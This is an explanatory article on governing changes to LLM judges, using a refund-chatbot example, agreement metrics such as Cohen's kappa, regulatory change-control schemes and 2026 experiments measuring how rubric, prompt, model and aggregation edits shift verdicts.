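# Change control for LLM judges: which changes tests can approve and which need a person

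## What is an LLM judge, and what counts as changing it?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that grades the output of another AI system. Its operators give it instructions, an output to grade and usually some reference material, and it returns a score or a verdict such as pass or fail. Companies and researchers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, which misses much of what makes an answer good or bad.

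Nobody has settled how to design an LLM judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, note that researchers typically choose the prompt, rating scale and model by intuition. They also cite an analysis of language-generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of those using an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgment. Operators later reword a judge's instructions, add criteria and switch models, and any of these changes can alter what a score means. Change control is the practice of deciding which changes may take effect, on what evidence and on whose authority.

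### A judge for a refund chatbot

Take an online shop whose support chatbot answers questions about refunds. Staff cannot read every conversation, so the shop runs a judge over them. For each answer the judge receives the refund policy, the conversation so far, the chatbot's answer and a rubric, which is the written list of criteria:

1. Does the answer state the refund period as the policy gives it?
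2. Does the answer avoid promising any refund or discount that the policy does not allow?
3. Did the chatbot confirm the customer's identity before it discussed the order?
4. Does the answer tell the customer what to do next?
5. Does the answer address the customer's question?

The judge replies Yes or No to each check, and the answer passes only if all five replies are Yes. The shop is invented, but Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) use this form of judge to grade security reports in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. Their judge receives an inventory of a computer system, a report on it and a list of yes/no checks, and returns only its replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also sketches a rubric for a refund agent, with criteria such as empathy and a clearly explained resolution. It uses ordinary code for whatever code can check, such as whether the refund went through.

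Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe a judge as a function, which in simplified notation is

$$E(t, c, x, r) = (y, e, f)$$

The inputs are the type of evaluation $t$ (grading one output alone, comparing two, or ranking a list), the criteria $c$, the item $x$ and any reference material $r$. The outputs are the result $y$, an explanation $e$ and feedback $f$ for improving the item. In the shop's case, $c$ is the rubric, $x$ the chatbot's answer and $r$ the policy.

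Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a reported score also depends on the judge model, the decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), the parser (the code that reads the verdict out of the model's text) and any rule for combining several verdicts. Changing any of these changes the function $E$, even if the rubric stays the same.

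### The parts that can change

| Part | In the refund judge | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and format | The instructions around the rubric | Present the five checks as one paragraph |
| Examples in the prompt | Two answers with their correct grades | Swap one for a recent complaint |
| Rubric checks | The five questions | Add "Does the answer apologise?" |
| Principles | General statements behind the checks, such as "promise only what the shop will honour" | Decide that goodwill vouchers are acceptable |
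| Score threshold | None with yes/no checks; on a 1 to 5 scale, the lowest passing score | Lower the pass mark from 5 to 4 |
| Aggregator | The rule "pass only if every reply is Yes" | Tolerate one No |
| Underlying model | The language model that applies the rubric | Move to the vendor's newer version |
| Pipeline | The code that fetches the policy and conversation and reads the replies | Send only the last answer |

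Teams change these parts separately. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of shop-chatbot conversations that is maintained by several automatic procedures. One rewrites only the rubric, and others swap only the examples. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, a maker of AI tools for schools, adjusts the rubric, the model and the number of repeated runs for each of 21 judges. An output fails only if every run fails it. The effects of such changes range from a few percentage points to almost the whole scale.

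The labels in the table can mislead, because an edit that looks like formatting can replace the aggregator. With a checklist, code applies the rule that every reply must be Yes. If the checklist is rewritten as a paragraph, the model weighs the points itself and may not count a borderline one as a failure. Asgari and colleagues give this explanation for the one dataset on which the format of their checks made a real difference.

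The pipeline is easy to overlook because it contains no grading criteria. In *SkillForge* (2026), a judge of technical-support replies receives a summary of the ticket, the dialogue, a human expert's reply and the agent's reply. Many of MagicSchool's judges receive only a single output, without the user's message, because the team wanted to leave out unnecessary context. The judge prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes the agent's instructions and tools, and restricts the judge to information that the agent could see. This choice matters for the refund judge because no model can answer check 3, on identity, from the chatbot's last answer alone.

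Staff use the principles to write both the rubric and the guidelines people follow when labeling example answers as good or flawed. A change to the principles can therefore leave both the rubric and the human labels out of date.

Noise and changes in the cases can also move the scores without any change to the judge. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* reports that judges score identical inputs differently from run to run. Kleinkop and colleagues define *judge drift* as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard when the stream of cases changes, for instance because customers start asking about a new product. Other writers use the term for changes in the judge itself. A wider sense that covers both kinds of change is more useful for a team that sees agreement falling and does not yet know why.

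### Where verdicts go

The same edit can be trivial or serious, depending on how the verdict is used. Feeding a dashboard is the mildest use. MagicSchool's verdicts feed dashboards, comparisons of product versions and analysts' review queues, and they never block a reply to a student or teacher. A bad verdict there wastes an analyst's time or misleads managers.

MagicSchool also uses its judges in launch checks, so they affect release decisions. The delivery company DoorDash built a judge into the tests for its shopping assistant, which must meet a set standard before release. A full regression test that took more than six hours by hand now takes about 20 minutes. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how engineers used to release a change to the company's support chatbot to a small share of users, often 1%,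 and read the transcripts. Once a judge takes over that reading, an edit that makes the judge too lenient can let a worse chatbot reach all users.

A live filter decides whether a user gets an answer. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compares an LLM judge with a layer of fixed rules as live filters for mental-health chatbots. On 50 benign cases, the judge blocked 4 and the rule layer blocked 22. The rules used facts that an earlier step extracted from each conversation, and the layer tended to block when that step failed. After a revision, the layer's block rate on 500 held-out conversations rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The new rules explained almost none of the increase, since they changed only one outcome when applied to the old facts. In 56 of the 80 blocked conversations, the extracted facts could not be parsed. An LLM judge's pipeline is also vulnerable to this kind of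 failure.

Training is the most consequential use because an error in the judge shapes the trained model, and restoring the old judge does not undo the training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training in which a judge checks a model's reasoning against each rubric item and the model is rewarded accordingly. One judge may also serve several uses. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, describe judges at Dropbox that feed search ranking, the generation of training data and offline evaluation. An edit intended for evaluation can therefore affect the training data too.

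### Measuring a judge against people

Suppose staff label 100 of the chatbot's answers by hand and the judge then grades the same 100.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say good | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Staff say flawed | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Correct passed* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes: 54/60, or 90%. *Flawed caught* is the share of flawed outputs that it fails: 34/40, or 85%. Asgari and colleagues report these two rates instead of accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, because accuracy depends on the mix of good and flawed cases. One of their model-written rubrics passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. That rubric is close to useless, but its accuracy would be 89% on a test set that is 90% flawed and 52% on an evenly split one.

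*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Judge and staff agree on 54 + 34 = 88 answers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.88. Had they graded independently at their own pass rates, both would have passed 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the answers and both would have failed 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, which puts chance agreement $p_e$ at 0.52. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.75$$

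Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If staff passed 60 of 100 answers, a judge that passed everything would agree with them on those 60 and still have a kappa of 0.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases and on how fine the labels are. If a judge passes 90% of correct answers and catches 85% of flawed ones, its kappa is 0.75 when half the answers are correct but 0.56 when 90% are. In *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skill, two judges reached kappas of 0.75 and 0.82 against a human annotator who named the kind of reply, and about 0.90 each when only pass or fail counted. A kappa measured on one test suite is therefore a poor standard for a judge on another.

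Matching averages are even weaker evidence. In the table, the judge and staff each pass 60 answers but disagree on 12 answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a real example from a chatbot that answers students' policy questions. Human raters and the judge scored whether answers rested on the retrieved policy text, on a scale from 0 to 2. The humans averaged 1.632 and the judge 1.667, yet weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.400.

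The usual measure for numerical scores is *mean absolute error*, the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human one, ignoring its direction. If staff give three answers 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives each of them 3, the mean absolute error is two-thirds of a point, even though the signed gaps cancel to zero. *Rank correlation*, often Spearman's, compares only the order of the scores and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than staff do has a rank correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 1. The extra point is harmless if the shop only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, but it is a serious problem if answers have to reach a pass mark.

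### Changing the judge and measuring the change

Change control has seven stages: propose, classify, test, approve, release, watch and reverse. Suppose the support manager notices that the refund judge fails answers offering a goodwill voucher, and proposes new wording for check 2. Someone classifies the edit by the harm it could do, which determines the tests and approval it needs. The team runs the old and new judges on the same labelled cases, and a person or an automated gate accepts or refuses the edit. On release, the team gives the new judge a version number and records it with every later score. The team then watches the verdicts and, if they go wrong, restores the previous version. They can do this only if someone has kept every part of the old judge and the vendor still offers the old model.

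Real processes often skip stages. In Kleinkop and colleagues' rubric-rewriting procedure, a model writes twelve candidate rubrics, the system scores them and the existing rubric on a small set of cases, and the highest-scoring one becomes the new rubric. This procedure has proposal, test and release stages, but no separate approval before release. When a vendor updates a model without notice, only the release stage remains.

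Even a team that follows every stage faces a problem that is less acute in ordinary software. Suppose the chatbot's pass rate climbs from 82% to 88% in the week the new wording goes live. The chatbot may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Yang and colleagues call this *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and it took real investigation to confirm that a vendor's upgrade of the judge model was the cause. Such a change may not be visible to the team. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a typical replacement in which the prompts and threshold stay the same and only the model's weights differ.

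Educational testing had the same problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what US pupils know over time. Its 1985–86 results suggested that reading had fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds and risen slightly among 13-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) investigated these results. Changes in the test's design were a suspected cause, and Education Week (1988) reported that the Education Department planned studies to validate how the test was run. Beaton later summarized the lesson: "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

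A shop that revises its refund policy has to update its judge, so it can't strictly follow the maxim, which would rule out any change. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) lists three options for NAEP when the test has to change: start a new trend line, run the old and new lines side by side for a few rounds, or continue the old line if what the test measures has barely changed. The side-by-side option also works for LLM judges, since a team can run the old and new judges on the same answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses another method, in which the current judge re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled items at intervals. Because the items never change, any real change in their scores comes from the judge.

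Fixed items show that the judge's verdicts have changed. Human labels can show whether the change is in the right direction, but only while they still reflect the standard the shop wants. The existing labels may or may not meet that condition for the voucher edit. If the policy always allowed vouchers and staff labelled accordingly, the old wording of check 2 was a mistake and the existing labels can be used to test the correction. If the shop has only now decided to allow vouchers, the labels still mark voucher answers as flawed, and the new judge will fail its test for doing what the shop intends.

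## How do other fields decide which changes need approval?

People in other fields have been deciding which changes need approval for decades. IT departments, medical device makers, banks and the European Union have written schemes for this, and researchers have surveyed software teams to see whether approval prevents failures. These schemes were not written for LLM judges and do not generally bind them, but a judge could fall under one if it is part of something the scheme covers, such as a medical device.

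### Approving a type of change in advance

ITIL (originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three types. A *standard change* is low-risk, routine and authorized in advance by the organization. According to ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026), the documentation for a commercial change-tracking product, it must be a change that staff make often, with repeatable steps and a history of success. Staff can then make it without approval from a colleague or from the change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. A *normal change* needs assessment and authorization each time. An *emergency change* has to be made quickly, for instance to end an outage, and may get less assessment.

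A normal change does not always need a committee's approval. According to *Change Enablement*, a university page on ITIL 4 from Metro State, the amount of assessment should match the risk, and organizations can delegate authorization to peer reviewers or automated tests. *ITIL v5 Compass*, an unofficial guide to the newest version, keeps the three types and classifies changes of unknown risk as normal. This classification is a sensible default for LLM judges. Rewriting a checklist as a paragraph, which can replace the aggregator, would start as a normal change. It could become a standard change only after the team had made it often enough to know its effects.

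The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed form of advance approval. The maker of a medical device generally needs a new FDA authorization for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden for a maker that expects to retrain its software repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again. The agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version and gives the plan the same three parts.

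Suppose a company sells software for hospital monitors that sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs suggest they are deteriorating. Nurses complain about false alarms, and the company expects to improve the software's model as it collects more data.

The first part of its plan, the *description of modifications*, lists the intended changes. The company might write that it will retrain the model on data from additional hospitals to reduce false alarms. The model will still use the same vital signs and serve the same patients, adults in intensive care.

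The second part, the *modification protocol*, sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, and fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand. The company might require a retrained model to detect at least as many deteriorations as the authorized one and raise fewer false alarms. The FDA distinguishes *tuning data*, which a developer uses to choose among candidate models, from *test data*, which the developer keeps out of training. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training and tuning data. Otherwise the company might approve a model that had learned only patterns specific to a few hospitals.

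The third part is the *impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks. For example, a change could reduce false alarms but lead to more missed deteriorations in a small group of patients, which an overall average would hide. The company could respond by reporting detection rates separately for each age group.

The authorization covers only what the plan describes. If the company wants to monitor children as well, or to predict deterioration an hour ahead, it has to go back to the FDA. A change that departs from the protocol also needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the current guidance. Within those bounds, the 2024 version of the guidance allows software to update models automatically, and it also covers updates that need human review.

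One FDA rule also limits how much small changes can add up. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. A team could apply the same idea to a judge by comparing every edited version with the last one that a person approved. Suppose a gate allows the share of flawed answers caught to drop by two percentage points, and compares each version only with the one before it. Ten edits that each lower the share by one point would all pass, and the refund judge would go from catching 85% of flawed answers to catching 75%.

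The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, before putting it on the market, and must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with these requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes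 in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act include a narrower definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems count as high-risk.

The part about purpose is useful for judges because a judge's purpose can change without any edit. If the shop's managers start using dashboard verdicts to block releases, an error has larger consequences even though the prompt, model and rubric stay the same. A change log that records only edits would not include this change.

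The refund shop could write its own three-part plan for replacing the example answers in the judge's prompt. The description would allow staff to swap an example for a newer one with the same grade, under the same refund policy. The protocol would name the test suite and the lowest acceptable rates for passing correct answers and catching flawed ones. In the impact assessment, the team might note that an example about late parcels could make the judge harsher on all complaints about late parcels, and add several such complaints to the test suite. A manager would approve the plan once, and the tests would then approve each swap. New wording that makes vouchers acceptable would fall outside the plan and need a person's approval.

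### Who should check a change

Someone still has to approve the plan and any change outside it. Bank supervisors have thought a lot about who that should be. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and an error in such a model can cost a bank a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on these models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted it as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017).

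The guidance is based on the principle of "effective challenge," which requires reviewers to have an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. Validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended, should generally be done by people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the testing, but an independent party must review their work critically and run additional checks.

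Material changes to a model need validation too. The FDIC recommends testing the original and adjusted models in parallel against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. The FDIC also tells banks to log every change to a model's code and to let only approved people make changes.

The guidance warns that complaints from a model's users tend to be one-sided, because users are less likely to challenge a result that favors them. The refund judge would have this problem. The chatbot's developers will soon notice if the judge fails good answers, because their pass rate will drop, but they have little reason to look for flawed answers that it passes. If the team edits the judge only in response to the developers' complaints, the judge will probably become more lenient over time, even if every complaint is justified.

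On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but adds that the quality of validation depends more on the rigor of the review than on the bank's organizational structure. This is a modest shift, since the 2011 text already described independence as a means to good incentives and allowed other ways of securing them.

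The new guidance puts more weight on *materiality*, which combines how much a bank's decisions depend on a model with what the bank uses the model for. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A team with an LLM judge may need a similar rule, for instance when a vendor withdraws the underlying model at short notice.

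This guidance does not cover LLM judges, even those that banks run, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. They do not treat the guidance as enforceable, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

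In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure or misuse. In its example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, customer impact and autonomy among the factors a bank may consider, both before deployment and when material changes occur. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Tying controls to consequences fits LLM judges well, since their verdicts have such different uses.

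### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Independent review takes time, so a team needs to know what it gains. The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report on its surveys from 2014 to 2017, which drew more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations. Respondents reported how their teams approved changes to live software: approval of every change by an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board; outside approval of high-risk changes only; peer review; or no approval process. They also reported how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of their changes failed.

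Approval from outside the team correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

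These are correlations in what people said about their own teams. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leans toward people who were already interested in modern software practices. The result on failures is also hard to interpret. Organizations with fragile or critical systems may be more likely to set up approval boards, and some set one up after a run of failures. If the boards then brought failure rates down to everyone else's level, the survey would find no correlation, even though the boards had worked. The result on speed is more convincing because a change that needs a board's approval has to wait for the board.

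The survey result conflicts with the bank guidance less than it seems to, because the two concern different kinds of review. A change advisory board often reads short summaries of many changes in one meeting, while a bank's validator examines a single model in detail and has to understand the business that uses it. Peer review, like bank validation, has a second knowledgeable person check the work before release. For the refund judge, a good reviewer would know the refund policy, have time to read the answers on which the old and new judges disagree, and not be responsible for the chatbot's pass rate. A colleague in customer support may fit this description better than a committee of senior managers. DORA also found that teams that required approval only for high-risk changes did not deliver noticeably worse, which is mildly encouraging.

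### Where the comparison with judges breaks down

A software test compares what a program does with what its specification requires. If the shop's payment code must never refund more than the customer paid, a programmer can rewrite the code completely, and the requirement and its tests still apply. Similarly, retraining the hospital monitor's model doesn't change what counts as a deteriorating patient. But a judge's rubric and principles are its specification, and an edit may change them.

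When software requirements change, a team can usually agree on the new requirement before writing the code, so the two decisions stay separate. In a judge's prompt, one sentence can both set the standard and tell the judge how to apply it. The voucher edit would read the same whether it corrected a misreading or set a new policy. Advance approval therefore works well for edits that help a judge apply an existing standard, but not for edits that change the standard. To tell the two apart, whoever classifies an edit has to know why its author proposed it.

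Parallel testing is also weaker for judges than for banks. A bank can eventually check a forecast that a borrower will repay a loan, because the borrower either repays or defaults. The shop rarely has a comparable outcome to check a judge's verdict that a chatbot's answer was clear and helpful. It can look at repeat complaints, but it mostly has to compare the verdict with a person's opinion, and that person may misread the policy too. Running the old and new judges on the same answers is still worthwhile, but the results can be no more reliable than the human labels used to check them.

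Judge failures are also harder to notice, which limits how far DORA's findings apply to judges. The surveys counted changes that degraded a service and needed a fix, and people usually notice those quickly because customers can't log in or pay. An edit that makes a judge too lenient shows up only as a higher pass rate, which few people investigate. A team that approves judge edits with little review and hears of no failures may not have looked for them.

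## How much does each kind of change move a judge's verdicts?

To sort changes by risk, a team needs to know roughly how much each kind moves the verdicts. Several 2026 experiments measured this by changing one part of a judge and keeping the rest fixed.

### What the checks ask for

Asgari and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments, each with two security problems, and prepared 72 reports on them. Twenty-four reports were correct, and the other 48 each had one flaw: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. The researchers knew the right verdict on every report because they had planted both the security problems and the flaws.

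They then varied what the checks asked for, how many there were, how the prompt presented them, and which of three Claude models applied them. One rubric had six hand-written checks per environment. For the other, a model wrote twelve checks per environment from the inventory alone. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the rubrics passed these shares of the correct reports:

| Presentation | Six hand-written checks | Twelve generated checks |
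|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, pass at 4 or above | 95.8% | 8.3% |

The hand-written and generated rubrics both caught every flawed report in all three formats. Across the three models, the hand-written rubric passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, and the generated rubric passed 0% to 4.2%. Changing the content of the checks moved this pass rate by about 90 points, while changing the format or model moved it by about 4 points, or one report out of 24.

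The generated checks were strict because they required things the task did not. One tested whether the report recommended disabling anonymous access, although the agent's job was only to report problems. A new check such as "Does the answer apologise?" would make the refund judge strict for the same reason. If 40% of good answers contain no apology, the check would fail that 40%.

Leaving out a requirement has the opposite effect. When the researchers gave the judge no rubric and asked only whether each report was correct, all three models passed every correct report. Sonnet also passed every report that missed a planted problem, while Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%.

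The hand-written rubric looks better here than it would in practice, because its author knew which problems the reports should mention. In a later test, it caught none of the reports that omitted a real exposure the author had not planned for. The finding about judge models covers only one vendor's models, and a new model can matter far more, as MagicSchool's fall from 97% to 11% after an upgrade shows.

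Even within the Claude family, the choice of model greatly affected verdicts when the rubric didn't specify what counted as good enough. In one test, a report passed only if it scored 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability, each rated on a generic 1 to 5 scale. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, because the models differ in how readily they give top marks. Changing the pass mark also had a large effect. Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports with a missed problem at a pass mark of 3, 58.3% at 4, and none at 5.

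### Why added checks multiply

When an output must pass every check, each check is another chance for a good output to fail. Suppose check $j$ passes a share $p_j$ of good outputs, and the checks make their mistakes independently. The rubric then passes

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

of the good outputs. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of them pass only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Nobody would spot the problem by looking at one check, since each is right on 95% of good outputs. If the mistakes all fell on the same outputs, the rubric would still pass 95%, and if no two checks ever failed the same output, it would pass 50%. Independence turned out to be a good approximation for Asgari and colleagues: across 12 versions of their rubrics, the product came within 2 points of the observed rate.

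Extra checks are harmless if good outputs already meet them. The judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports with two hand-written checks, 74.0% with four, and 100% with six, and it passed 95.8% of correct reports each time. The first four generated checks cut the share of correct reports that passed to 20.8%.

The same problem appeared with human labels. RAGTruth is a public dataset of AI-written answers and summaries in which people marked statements that the source did not support. Going from three generic checks to ten cut the share of faithful responses that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%, and raised the share of flawed responses caught only from 92.5% to 95.0%. One check forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. It failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run, because answering from several passages takes light inference, which the annotators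 had accepted.

In the RAGTruth example mentioned earlier, changing the format in effect replaced the aggregator. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph, it passed 75.0% of faithful responses.

Changing the aggregator openly can have an even larger effect. The model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports when it required every reply to be Yes. Allowing one No raised the rate to 69.4%, with the judge's replies unchanged. Three rounds in which a model reviewed and reworded the rubric had left the rate at 5.6%.

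A more tolerant rule will pass any flawed output that only one check catches. This would be a problem for the refund judge, because an answer that promises a forbidden refund may be clear, relevant and otherwise accurate, so that only check 2 fails it.

### Rewording the instructions

Asgari and colleagues changed how the prompt presented the checks, while *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reworded the instructions themselves. It tested 25 judges on 880 items, using pairs of instructions that ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw every item twice with each wording, so the researchers could measure its ordinary noise, meaning how often it disagreed with itself on an identical prompt, and subtract that from its disagreement across wordings.

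After this correction, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 percentage points when judges picked the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they picked the better of two responses, 5.7 when they gave yes/no verdicts on facts, and 18.1 when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The drop for a yes/no rubric like the refund judge's is probably near the lower figures. These figures include flips in both directions, so the pass rate may hardly change even when many individual verdicts do.

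*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects from rewording. The study compared an original judge prompt with four paraphrases, using five models and 12 datasets. Repeating an identical prompt gave a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts) of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The use of kappa probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, because it discounts chance agreement and so tends to fall faster than the raw agreement rate.

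Summary statistics can hide this instability. On the three datasets with human scores, the original prompt's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best paraphrase's. But when judges compared four models on the correctness of their answers, rewording the prompt changed the models' rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons. On one set of dialogues, rewording never changed the rankings. A team that uses its judge to choose between two chatbots should check whether rewording the prompt changes the choice, as well as whether the judge's scores still correlate with human scores.

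Running the judge repeatedly does not necessarily remove the effect of switching to an equivalent prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared the majority preferences under two equivalent prompts, using 20 trials per question. One judge kept the same preference on 8 of 10 questions and the other on 7. Ten questions is a very small sample, but noise in single runs probably doesn't explain all of the changes.

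A rewording meant to improve a prompt can help on one task and hurt on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The number of passing cases rose from 4 of 30 to 22 on a task that required extracting data in a strict format, but fell from 26 of 30 to 9 on questions that required cited answers from supplied text. With a gentler version, written to avoid any conflict with the task's own instructions, Qwen still passed five fewer cases on the second task than it had with the original prompt. Commey tested application prompts and scored the outputs with fixed code, so the numbers do not apply to judges. But a judge also has to follow several instructions at once, and a general reminder to be thorough could help it with one check and make it too strict on another.

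The best wording also depends on the model. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, began with 37 models and five styles of judge prompt, and compared the verdicts with one annotator's labels on 534 cases. Large models mostly did best when the prompt made them reason step by step, while most smaller ones did better with a short prompt or a plain list of criteria. A prompt that a team has tuned for one model may therefore work poorly with its replacement.

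Reasoning prompts also caused formatting errors. On cases that tested whether an attack had broken through a model's safeguards, models of up to 32 billion parameters returned correctly formatted replies only 74% to 85% of the time. If the parser counts an unreadable reply as a failure, the pass rate drops even though the judge's standard has not changed.

### Running several judges

Another way to change a judge is to run it more than once or add other models. Suppose a single run wrongly fails 8% of good answers and catches 95% of flawed ones. Under MagicSchool's rule, an answer fails only if all three runs fail it. If the runs make their errors independently, all three fail a good answer $0.08^3$ of the time, or 0.05%, and a flawed one $0.95^3$ of the time, or 86%. Adopting the rule almost eliminates wrongful failures but raises the share of flawed answers missed from 5% to 14%.

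Runs of the same model tend to make the same errors, though. If they always agree, three runs give the same result as one. For a case in between, suppose half of each run's errors are on answers that every run gets wrong, and the other half are independent. Then 4% of good answers fail every time, however many runs are added. The table gives the share of good answers wrongly failed, followed by the share of flawed answers caught.

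| Rule for three runs | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail only if all three fail | 0.05% / 86% | 4.0% / 90% | 8% / 95% |
| Fail if at least two fail | 1.8% / 99.3% | 4.5% / 97.3% | 8% / 95% |
| Fail if any one fails | 22% / 99.99% | 15.5% / 97.5% | 8% / 95% |

Under the first rule, shared errors reduce both the benefit and the drawback. A team that assumed the errors were independent would expect 5 wrongful failures in 10,000 good answers, but would get about 400 in the case shown in the middle column.

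Real judges share many errors, even when they are different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine in which every judge was wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

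$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Three judges with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes.

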